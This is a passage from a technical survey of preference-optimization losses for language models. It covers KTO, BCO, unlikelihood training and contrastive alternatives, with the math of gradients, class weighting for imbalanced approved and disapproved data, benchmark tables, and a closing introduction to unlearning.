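The rule can't be used to choose weights when one of the labels is missing. With no approved outputs, the effective ratio is zero whatever λ_D is, and with no disapproved outputs, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. KTO can still run in both cases, since the loss on each example depends on that example's own label and on z0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO with approved outputs alone and λ_D set to 1, and compared the result with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 is a test judged by a GPT-4 model, and TydiQA consists of questions in several languages.

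| Score after training on approved outputs only | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO, β = 0.1 | KTO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval | 54.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| TydiQA | 25.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.17 | 5.46 | 5.31 |
| Average | 29.7 | 31.1 | 29.6 |

With β at 0.01, the model scored within about 2 points of fine-tuning on every test. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a small β ties the model less tightly to the reference model. At this β, the gradient coefficient for an output 50 nats above the reference point is still 94 percent of its starting value. Because the coefficient multiplying the gradient of log π(y|x) is almost constant, the update is nearly the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

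With β at 0.1, saturation begins sooner and the results differ more. KTO's higher average comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 12.5 and fine-tuning scored 1.0, and its average over the other five tests is slightly lower than fine-tuning's. These GSM8K scores are far below the 39.0 that Zephyr had before KTO training in the other experiments, so comparing the two sets of runs would mean little. Within this set, training on approved outputs alone produced a model much like a fine-tuned one, with no sign of collapse.

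Hugging Face's documentation only briefly covers training on disapproved outputs alone. The company advises that a dataset should in theory have at least one output of each kind, but adds that some users have run KTO successfully with only one kind. It recommends a conservative learning rate for users who have only disapproved outputs. It gives no figures for these runs and doesn't define success, so its remarks are evidence only that such training doesn't always fail.

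Hugging Face generally recommends learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, and normally no more than 10⁻⁶ when β is 0.1. It also advises lowering the rate when β is lower. A conservative rate is presumably near the bottom of the recommended range.

The loss function gives some reason for that caution. If z0 stays at zero, as it probably would with nothing but penalties, each disapproved output adds λ_U σ(βr) to the loss, and its push on the model weakens as the log-ratio r falls. At β = 0.1, the push falls to 42 percent of its starting size at r = −20 and to 3 percent at −50. At β = 0.01, the same reductions come only at −200 and −500, so the penalties stay strong until r is much lower, with no approved output to pull the model in a particular direction. Hugging Face's usual sign of progress, a growing gap between the average rewards of approved and disapproved outputs, also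 can't be measured without approved outputs.

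## How later binary-feedback methods handle unequal data

KTO compares each output with a reference point, z0, which cannot fall below zero. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that this floor hinders training. Their method, BCO, calculates its reference point from the labelled outputs, weighting the approved and disapproved classes equally. This helps with unequal counts, but BCO still needs a separate correction when approved and disapproved outputs come from different kinds of prompt.

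### Why a classifier on single outputs relates to DPO

BCO treats the language model as a classifier that predicts whether people will approve of an output. The score for an output is R = β r(x, y), the log-ratio times a constant, and σ(R) is the predicted probability of approval. Improving the predictions means changing the language model, because there is no separate classifier network. The loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier, −log σ(R) for an approved output and −log σ(−R) for a disapproved one.

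Suppose a prompt has a preferred output with score R_w and a dispreferred one with score R_l. Written out, the DPO loss on the pair is

log(1 + exp(R_l − R_w))

and the two classifier losses add up to

log(1 + exp(R_l − R_w) + exp(−R_w) + exp(R_l))

The two extra terms are always positive, so the classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Each part of the classifier loss involves only one output, so a trainer can compute it without pairs. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing an upper bound isn't the same as minimizing the DPO loss itself.

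### The reward shift

Subtracting the same number δ from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because DPO depends only on the gap between them. But it changes the extra terms to exp(−(R_w − δ)) and exp(R_l − δ), whose sum is smallest when δ lies halfway between the two scores. BCO therefore sets

δ = ½ (average R of approved outputs + average R of disapproved outputs)

and smooths it with a moving average. Each class contributes half of δ whatever its size, so 10,000 disapproved outputs don't drown out 1,000 approved ones.

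The earlier KTO example had an approved output with a log-ratio of 5, a disapproved one with −25, and β = 0.1. The scores are therefore 0.5 and −2.5, and δ is −1. The shift lowers the classifier loss from 0.55 to 0.40, which is still a rather loose upper bound on the DPO loss of 0.05. Its effect on the gradients is more useful. Both outputs are now 1.5 from the reference point and have the same coefficient, 0.18. The approved output's coefficient would be five times the disapproved one's without the shift, and was about four times as large under KTO with z0 at 2.

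A negative δ, as here, is normal. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own outputs equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be above zero. Outputs in a training set often resemble what the reference model would write, particularly if the trainer has already fine-tuned it on them, so their average log-ratio tends to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. BCO's δ can become negative as this average falls, whereas KTO's z0 can't go below zero.

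When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a collection of preference pairs, KTO's reference point, z0, dropped to zero early in training. Pairs supply equal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs, so this drop can happen even without an imbalance. In the same comparison, KTO and an unshifted version of BCO stayed fairly close to the reference model, while BCO and DPO moved further from it.

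Hugging Face's library also offers an unpaired version of a loss called APO-zero, which drops the estimated reference point. The loss is 1 − σ(βr) on an approved output and σ(βr) on a disapproved one, which is KTO with z0 fixed at zero. This avoids scoring mismatched pairs, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that setting z0 to zero lowered KTO's scores on reasoning tests by several points.

BCO's gradient also stays large on examples that the model gets badly wrong, where KTO's gradient shrinks. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a loss function with the same −log σ shape gave worse reasoning scores than standard KTO. Jung and colleagues tested BCO on judged chat responses, so their results don't rule out a similar drop in reasoning scores.

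### BCO compared with KTO

With GPT-4o as the judge, KTO generally did worse than DPO on two preference-pair datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, while BCO mostly matched DPO. The BCO models also wrote longer answers. On Capybara, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 417 tokens after BCO and 323 after KTO. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain some of BCO's advantage over KTO.

The comparison on unequal data used HelpSteer2, which has two answers to each prompt, both rated for helpfulness. Jung and colleagues counted a score of 4 as approval and anything lower as disapproval. This gave 14,442 labelled outputs, of which 38.65 percent were approved. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an older GPT-4.

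| Model and training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.86 |
| with KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 |
| with DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 |
| with BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| with KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| with DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| with BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

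BCO beats KTO in every column. On Arena-Hard, the margins are about 3 points and each score has an uncertainty of about 2, so neither Arena-Hard result is decisive alone. Longer answers don't explain BCO's lead with Qwen on Arena-Hard, because its answers were slightly shorter than KTO's.

The weights Jung and colleagues report for KTO are a bigger worry. They balanced the classes for BCO by repeating approved examples, but for KTO they report setting λ_U, the weight on disapproved outputs, to 1.58. Disapproved outputs were already the majority, so this setting gives an effective ratio of approved to disapproved weight of 0.40. Putting 1.58 on the approved outputs would have given almost exactly 1. Either the paper has the wrong symbol or KTO ran with disapproved outputs outweighing approved ones by 2.5 to 1. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' own sweep, a ratio of 0.5 already did serious damage,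 so the results on UltraFeedback and Capybara, where the counts were equal, are safer evidence.

### When approved and disapproved outputs answer different prompts

Suppose a chatbot is good at writing and bad at hard coding questions. It collects 1,000 approvals and 1,000 disapprovals, divided as follows.

| Topic | Approved | Disapproved | Corrected weight per disapproved output | Disapproved total after correction |
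|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 900 | 1/9 | 100 |
| Writing | 900 | 100 | 9 | 900 |

The totals are equal, so KTO's rule is satisfied with both weights at 1. But nine in ten coding labels are disapprovals. Training can reduce the loss on most coding examples by making anything like an ordinary coding answer less likely, whether good or bad. The probabilities of all possible outputs for a coding prompt must still sum to one, so some other kind of output becomes more likely, perhaps a refusal or a few paragraphs of advice with no code.

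A class weight can't balance both topics when coding has nine disapprovals for every approval and writing has the reverse, because the weight applies equally to both. Raising λ_D, the weight on approvals, to 9 balances the coding labels, but approvals in writing then outweigh disapprovals by 81 to 1. BCO's reward shift, δ, doesn't fix this either, because it is a single number for both topics.

The problem also undermines the argument linking BCO to DPO. That argument starts from pairs of approved and disapproved outputs for the same prompt, then splits the loss into one average for each class. If the classes have different prompts, the sum of the two averages is no longer an upper bound on the DPO loss for any set of pairs.

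The first draft of the BCO paper, from April 2024, included a correction called underlying distribution matching. The trainer fits a small classifier that uses only the prompt to estimate the probability p that it comes from the approved set. The trainer then multiplies the loss on each disapproved output by p/(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.1 for coding and 0.9 for writing, which gives the weights in the table. Approvals and disapprovals now balance within each topic, so the topic no longer predicts the label.

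The correction reduces the 1,000 disapproved outputs to the equivalent of about 123 equally weighted ones, according to the survey-sampling formula from the last section. It also gives coding only a tenth of the total weight, although coding is where users are unhappy. A trainer who mainly wants better code could instead reweight the approved outputs to match the disapproved prompts, with a weight of 9 for coding and 1/9 for writing. This also balances both topics and puts nine tenths of the weight on coding, but it relies heavily on 100 approved coding answers. If there were no approved coding answers, the original correction would give every disapproved coding answer a weight of zero.

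The version that Jung and colleagues published in July 2025 omits the correction, and its data barely test the problem. They dropped HelpSteer2 prompts whose two answers had the same score, so a prompt can have at most one approved answer. The counts imply that about 77 percent of prompts have one answer of each kind and the rest have two disapproved ones. In labels from users, approved and disapproved outputs are unlikely to share prompts this often. In Han and colleagues' data, for instance, people seldom sent a heart to a refusal, so prompts that call for refusals would fall almost entirely in one class.

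### Labels for steps and functions

Sampling several answers to each prompt is a simpler way to keep the prompts similar. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each maths problem and kept at most two pairs of correct and incorrect ones. If all eight were wrong, they added the reference solution, and if all eight were right, they dropped the problem. KTO doesn't need equal numbers, but they kept them equal for a fair comparison with methods that use pairs.

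Step-KTO adds a second KTO loss for individual reasoning steps, which a larger language model labels right or wrong. The correct steps in a wrong solution can therefore count as approved. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 63.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 60.6 percent for ordinary KTO and 53.4 percent before either. The difference between the two methods is 13 problems, which could easily be chance. The main text gives no values for λ_D and λ_U. The training data had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which left little imbalance between solutions for these weights to correct, but Lin and colleagues did not balance the step labels.

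In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to code by splitting each program into functions and testing each function separately. The resulting labels locate faults well. Replacing the functions marked wrong with correct versions repaired 74.9 percent of failing programs, while replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9 percent.

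The data had about 2.5 approved functions for every disapproved one, and Nechnech and colleagues left all the class weights at 1. Across three training runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, their method had an average pass rate of 12.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 10.9 percent for KTO on whole programs. On BigCodeBench Hard, the averages were 12.8 and 11.3 percent. The gains amount to a few problems on each test, though they appeared in all three runs.

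Nechnech and colleagues then tried a weight of 2.5 on disapproved outputs, the value KTO's rule would give for the functions. Training on functions with this weight left the LiveCodeBench score at 12.7 percent, but training on whole programs with it cut the score to 4.9 percent, below the original model's 10.0 percent. They suggest that the surplus of approved outputs reflected how often a strong model succeeds, so extra weight on failures weakened the reinforcement of successes too much.

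That explanation is only partly convincing. About 5,000 of the 11,440 training programs were reference solutions that the researchers had added as approved examples, so the model's own outputs don't account for the whole surplus. The figure of 2.5 is also a ratio of functions, not whole programs. The ratio for whole programs could be from about 1.3 to 7, because each problem supplied at most one passing and one failing program besides its reference solution. The two reweighted models also had identical scores on the other six tests, so the drop seems more like a problem specific to LiveCodeBench, such as the format of the answers, than a general loss of ability.

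Biased labels can also create an imbalance. When Nechnech and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge the functions in place of the tests, it rejected 94.1 percent of the functions that failed the tests but approved only 52.2 percent of those that passed. At those rates, a ratio of 2.5 approved functions to each disapproved one falls to about 0.64. Training on the judge's labels lowered the BigCodeBench Hard score by about a quarter, to below that of ordinary KTO. A class weight could restore the ratio, but nearly half of the correct functions would still have the wrong label.

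### Experiments that change the ratio or the weights

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-Align*, varied the weight on disapproved outputs, λ_U, while training Qwen3-8B to answer factual questions. Their loss is KTO with extra weight on some parts of the model's reasoning. They had 4,830 approved outputs and 2,143 disapproved ones, so KTO's current rule allows a λ_U from about 1.5 to 2.25. Accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, was highest, at 37.34 percent, with λ_U at 1.5. At 2.0, which the rule also allows, accuracy fell to 31.69 percent, below the 34.10 percent the model scored before training.

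The way Wang and colleagues chose their examples may be part of the reason. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. They approved its reasoning on questions it got right only with reasoning and disapproved its reasoning on questions it got right only without, so no question can appear in both classes. A heavier penalty may therefore have discouraged reasoning in general, and the original model scored only 22.66 percent without reasoning.

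Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, varied the ratio of approved to disapproved examples used to train LLaDA-8B-Instruct. This is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Calculating its exact output probabilities takes too much computation, so they used an estimated lower bound in KTO's loss. They removed approved examples in one set of runs and disapproved examples in the other, adjusting the class weights each time to keep the weighted counts equal. Removing approved examples reduced the model's win rate much more than removing disapproved ones.

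This fits the idea that an approved output gives a trainer more information than a disapproved one. The reference point may also have contributed. Jindal and colleagues used the average log-ratio of the whole batch, which is closer to the larger class. If one approved output has a log-ratio of 5 and ten disapproved ones have −25, the average is about −22. With β at 0.1, the approved output is so far above this reference point that its coefficient, before weighting, is less than a quarter of each disapproved one's. BCO's midpoint of −10 would have given the two classes equal coefficients.

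## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of unwanted tokens

KTO and its successors limit penalties by measuring how far each output has moved from a reference model. Unlikelihood training is older and needs no reference model. Its penalty weakens as the unwanted text becomes improbable, and trainers usually apply it to single tokens instead of whole outputs. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves, and it worked well for that purpose. But the models in that paper and in the later experiments below also trained on good text, so the results aren't evidence that a model can learn from disapproved outputs alone.

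### The penalty and its gradient

Suppose the trainer doesn't want token c at some position, and the model gives it probability p(c). The unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p(c))

The unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token c, −log(1 − p(c)), is the ordinary prediction loss for the event that the model produces anything except c. It can't fall below zero, unlike log p(c), which is the quantity minimized by gradient ascent on the prediction loss for c.

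The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to p(c) is 1/(1 − p(c)). Under a softmax, the derivative of p(c) is p(c)(1 − p(c)) with respect to the token's own score and −p(c)p_j with respect to the score of another token j. A downhill step of size η therefore changes the scores as follows:

z_c changes by −η p(c)

z_j changes by +η p(c) × p_j / (1 − p(c)), for every other token j

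Each change in unlikelihood training equals the gradient-ascent change multiplied by the odds of the unwanted token, p(c)/(1 − p(c)). The two methods agree when p(c) is one half and differ greatly when it is near 0 or 1.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push on its score, gradient ascent | Push on its score, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
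| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C at probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, three gradient-ascent steps lowered A's score by 0.40, then 0.56, then 0.77. Three unlikelihood steps of the same size lower it by 0.60, then 0.36, then 0.23, leaving the probabilities at about 0.17, 0.71 and 0.12. The penalty weakens as A becomes less likely, but B still gains nearly all the probability that A loses, as it did under gradient ascent.

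Welleck and colleagues' token-level objective adds the penalty to the ordinary prediction loss on the correct next token x:

−log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every unwanted token at that position, and α sets the weight of the penalties. With one unwanted token and η = 1, a step changes the scores by these amounts:

correct token x: 1 − p(x) + α p(c) p(x) / (1 − p(c))

unwanted token c: −(1 + α) p(c)

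any other token j: −p_j + α p(c) p_j / (1 − p(c))

The ordinary loss already lowers the score of every token except the correct one, and the unlikelihood term, weighted by α, lowers the score of the unwanted token c further. The scores of the remaining tokens fall when p(c) is below 1/(1 + α), which is one half when α is 1, and rise when p(c) is above it.

This gradient also works well when there are far more unwanted tokens than correct ones. A position in a text has one correct next token but may have hundreds of unwanted ones. Under gradient ascent, 500 unwanted tokens with tiny probabilities would each get a push of nearly 1 on their own scores, almost 500 in total, while the push on the correct token never exceeds 1. Under unlikelihood, the pushes on the unwanted tokens add up to α times their combined probability, which can't exceed α however many there are. The trainer therefore doesn't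 need a class weight to correct for the counts.

The token-level objective penalizes repeats only at positions in human-written text, but the worst repetition builds up in text the model generates. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version. The model continues a passage, and the trainer applies the penalty −log(1 − p(c)) to every token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated phrase. These disapproved tokens are on-policy, and each was the model's most likely next token, so p(c) is often high and the penalty is strong.

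When the model generates its own continuation, there is no correct next token to train on, so the sequence-level loss has no likelihood term. To keep likelihood in the training, Welleck and colleagues randomly chose for each update, with equal probability, either the sequence-level penalty or the token-level loss from the model's original training.

### Repetition before and after

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. After ordinary training, the model often repeated itself under greedy search, which always chooses the most likely next word. About 43 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Given a passage about the languages in a song, the model wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times.

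The token-level penalty treated every word that had already appeared in the passage as unwanted, except the correct next word. This rule needs no human labels. It is crude because it penalizes common words such as "the" wherever a different word comes next, but these are among the words the model overused.

Token-level training ran for up to 150,000 updates, and sequence-level fine-tuning took 1,500 more. In each sequence-level update, the model was given 50 words and generated the next 100. The table gives results on the test articles. Beam search keeps the ten most promising partial continuations at each step, instead of one. Lower perplexity means a model predicts human text better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

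| Training | Repeats, greedy search | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Ordinary, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level penalty accounted for most of the reduction in repetition. About 750 updates with this penalty, interleaved with as many ordinary updates, cut repetition in greedy decoding by more than two thirds without raising perplexity. Token-level training took far longer, reduced repetition less and raised perplexity by 5 percent.

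Perplexity held up less well when Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web text. Sequence-level training cut its repeats from 50.6 to 4.2 percent and its perplexity from 20.75 to 18.49. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles lowered perplexity further, to 15.82, so much of the improvement in perplexity came from learning to predict Wikipedia, and the model trained with penalties learned this less well.

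The choice of unwanted tokens can matter little when penalties are mild. In another experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalized a random 10 percent of the tokens in each continuation, whether or not they were repeats. On the validation articles, greedy repetition fell from 42.9 to 25.3 percent, and perplexity improved slightly. Targeting repeats instead cut repetition to 13.0 percent. The random version probably worked because many of the tokens were repeats anyway, and because the penalty is strongest on tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

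Penalizing a random 90 percent of the tokens returned greedy repetition to 43.4 percent and halved the number of different words in the continuations, from 10,600 to 5,300. Likelihood updates made up half of training in this run too, so they didn't guarantee a good result when the penalties applied to nearly everything the model wrote.

In the human evaluation, crowdworkers read a passage with two continuations and chose the more natural one. The model with both kinds of unlikelihood training beat the ordinary model in 82 percent of comparisons. Sequence-level training alone won 71 percent and token-level training alone won 57 percent. All but the token-level result were statistically significant.

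These comparisons used beam search, which made the ordinary model repeat itself more than greedy search did. A harder test compares unlikelihood training with methods that avoid repeats without changing the model. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely ones, and beam blocking forbids any four-word sequence from appearing twice. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model to these alternatives 59 and 60 percent of the time, respectively, but neither result was statistically significant. Language researchers, who made fewer judgements, preferred it 83 and 74 percent of the time, and both results were significant. The unlikelihood model therefore has a clear advantage over the ordinary model with beam search, but the evidence that it beats nucleus sampling and beam blocking comes mainly from the researchers.

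### Contradictions as labelled outputs

An automatic rule chose the unwanted tokens in these experiments. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) instead applied the penalty to whole labeled replies, which is much closer to binary feedback. The data came from Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, is compatible with it or contradicts it. About 310,000 training pairs of the first two kinds served as approved outputs and 110,000 contradictions as disapproved ones. The model trained with the ordinary loss on approved replies and with −log(1 − p) on every token of disapproved replies. The two sets didn't need to share prompts.

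The starting model was a Transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and then on ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Contradictions were often easier for it to predict than acceptable replies. The last column of the table gives the model's perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 conversation.

| Perplexity | Natural entailment | Artificial entailment | Neutral reply | Contradiction | ConvAI2 |
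|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlikelihood training | 8.54 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| After | 9.1 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 248.9 | 11.9 |

"Natural" entailments are pairs that occurred together in a real conversation, and "artificial" ones are pairs the dataset's makers matched by meaning. Between a neutral reply and a contradiction, the model gave the neutral reply the higher probability 18 percent of the time before training and 78 percent afterwards.

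All of this gain came from making contradictions less likely. The approved replies became less likely too, even though the model trained directly on examples of each kind. This is probably because contradictions share most of their words with acceptable replies, so the penalty affected both. Perplexity rose most for artificial entailments, by 52 percent.

However, the model learned to use the context. When the speaker had said that they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker had said that they did like running, the perplexity of "I love running" fell and that of "I despise running" rose.

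On full conversations, the training had a smaller effect but better side effects. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and both kinds of approved reply became more likely. The model ranked neutral replies above contradictions 69.8 percent of the time, up from 36.8 percent. These tests measure how the model ranks replies written by people, so they don't show how often it would contradict itself when writing its own replies.

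In a separate experiment on overused words, Li and colleagues also showed the effect of α by raising it from 1 to 1,000. They weighted the penalty on each word by how much more often the model used it than people did.

| α | Share of output from the most frequent words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No unlikelihood | 49.1% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 |
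| 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 |
| Human text | 40.0% | – |

α had to be so large because the word weights are small. A word that makes up 4 percent of the model's output and 3 percent of human text gets a weight of only about 0.01, so an α of 100 gives its penalty roughly the same strength as the ordinary loss. Values of α can therefore be compared between experiments only when the unwanted tokens have similar weights. Matching the human share exactly raised perplexity by about a quarter.

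### Unlikelihood from the start of training

The experiments so far used unlikelihood to correct narrow faults. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested it as a general way to train a model from scratch on text that includes bad examples. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. Unlikelihood training applied the ordinary loss to segments that scored above a threshold and the unlikelihood penalty to every token in the rest.

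The main alternative was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and uses the ordinary loss on everything. The model learns to predict bad text only after the "bad" marker, and the user later prompts it with the "good" one. The model thus learns from disapproved text without a penalty on any of it. Korbak and colleagues also tried removing bad documents from the data, and two methods that weight the likelihood loss by the scores.

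Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding bad text and keeping the model's abilities. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Unlikelihood produced uneven results:

| Aim | α | Reduction in unwanted text | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | 1 | Large, and the most resistant to hostile prompts | Very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage |
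| Avoiding personal information | 1 | Slight, and the least resistant to hostile prompts | Similar to ordinary training |
| Following the style guide | 0.01 | Slight | Lowest scores on programming problems |

Korbak and colleagues describe the method's success as highly task-dependent but don't explain why. One possible reason is that the gradient of the penalty is large only where the model already assigns a high probability to the unwanted token. Insults use a small set of predictable words, but any particular name or phone number is already improbable, so the penalty on it is weak and does little to stop the model from producing the many others.

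The code results probably have a different explanation. A line can break the style guide because of one missing space, but the penalty applies to all its tokens, most of which are correct code. They chose α by weighing unwanted text against general ability, so their choice of 0.01 suggests that stronger penalties did more harm than good. A similar problem could explain the toxicity model's poor word prediction, since most words in an offensive sentence are ordinary.

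### The missing comparison with the correct token

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, criticize unlikelihood for penalizing an unwanted token without comparing its probability with the correct token's. If the unwanted token has a probability of 0.05 and the correct one 0.01, the model would choose the unwanted token five times as often, but unlikelihood's downward push on its score is only 0.05. The ordinary loss helps by pushing the correct token's score up by 0.99, but it treats the unwanted token like any other.

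Their alternative adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary one:

log(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z_x))

With one unwanted token, this has the same form as the DPO loss, with the scores of two tokens in place of the rewards of two outputs. The push equals p(c)/(p(c) + p(x)), which is 0.83 in the example. It lowers the unwanted token's score, raises the correct token's score by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged.

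Jiang and colleagues also point out that unwanted tokens can interfere with each other. A penalty on one raises the scores of all the others, including those that the trainer also wants to suppress. When α is 1, this effect can outweigh the direct penalties only if another unwanted token has a probability above two thirds. The effect disappears as training lowers that token's probability, so the problem is probably temporary.

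They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 with each loss and measured repetition under greedy search.

| Fine-tuning | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity | Perplexity on 50-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9% | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.93 | 26.63 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 14.4% | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| Contrastive | 0.8% | 18.72 | 64.01 |
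| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

The reduction in repetition is impressive, but the comparison has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues trained the sequence-level model at a tenth of the other models' learning rate, because at the higher rate it produced long ungrammatical repetitions. This suggests the method is less stable, but the lower rate also gave the model less chance to improve. The contrastive model predicted short texts far worse than any other model did. Human judges preferred the contrastive model's writing in 48 percent of comparisons and the sequence-level model's in 43 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Jiang and colleagues had removed highly repetitive texts from that comparison, which excluded the contrastive model's main advantage.

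The models' measured confidence fits the idea that penalizing a token doesn't specify which token should replace it. Late in its continuations, the sequence-level unlikelihood model gave low probabilities even to the tokens it chose, which were only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

Lin, Han and Joty (2021) make a more serious criticism in *Straight to the Gradient*, that unlikelihood training can lower the probability of the correct token. When the unwanted token's probability, p(c), exceeds 1/(1 + α), the gradient on the correct token's score has a size greater than 1, which grows with the correct token's probability. They argue that training would therefore lower that probability to shrink the gradient. This is a mistake, because gradient descent follows the gradient's direction and doesn't minimize its size. That direction always raises the correct token's score. With one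 unwanted token and an α of 1 or less, the score also rises more than any other, so a small step raises the correct token's probability too.

With a very large α, the correct token can lose probability for another reason. Suppose α is 20, the unwanted token has a probability of 0.20, another wrong token has 0.79 and the correct one has 0.01. The correct token's score rises by 1.04, but the other wrong token's score rises by 3.16, so the other wrong token gains probability and the correct one loses it.

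Lin and colleagues' experimental results are more persuasive than this argument. Their method, ScaleGrad, keeps the ordinary loss but scales down the probabilities of words that haven't yet appeared before computing it, so the model has to raise those probabilities further to reach the same loss. On Wikitext-103, averaged over three runs, token-level unlikelihood with α at 1 reduced repeated three-word sequences from 42.4 to 29.1 percent but raised perplexity from 13.24 to 16.06. ScaleGrad did better on both measures, with 14.3 percent repeats and a perplexity of 14.20, though they didn't compare it with the stronger sequence-level version of unlikelihood.

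Later work has also modified the penalty itself. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) aimed to stop chatbots from copying passages from the reference text they receive. At each position, the method penalizes only the word from the reference text with the highest predicted probability. It also multiplies the penalty by a factor that rises from 0 to 2 as that word's probability rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty fades even faster than in the original method as the word becomes less likely.

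Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline they call unlikelihood, which raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the dispreferred one. An optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 weights the second term. This description also fits gradient ascent on the dispreferred output, so a poor result for a baseline called unlikelihood doesn't necessarily mean that the −log(1 − p) loss failed.

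The contrastive loss and ScaleGrad both require the correct next token, which a disapproved reply with no approved alternative doesn't provide. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) instead compares each token of a disapproved reply with another token to which the model assigns a high probability at that position. This other token isn't necessarily a good one, so the method still depends on the model having reasonable alternatives.

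## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization in unlearning

In the unlikelihood experiments, the models always trained on good text as well as the penalties. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of specific data from a trained model, have tried penalties both with and without good text. Gradient ascent, the simplest penalty, ruins a model within a few dozen updates. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a penalty that weakens as the disapproved output becomes less likely, delays the damage considerably, but its best results still come from runs that also train on good text.

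### Unlearning as training on disapproved outputs

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. A person may want a company to delete their private details, or a publisher may object to a copied book. Retraining a large model without that data would solve the problem exactly, but it costs far too much. Researchers therefore look for a short round of fine-tuning that has nearly the same effect.

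The forget set is the data to remove, and every output in it is disapproved. The retain set is the rest of the training data. Training on only the forget set is negative-only training without an anchor. A trainer can add an anchor by also minimizing the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, called a retain loss. But the retain set contains answers to other questions, so it doesn't show the model what to write in place of a forgotten answer.

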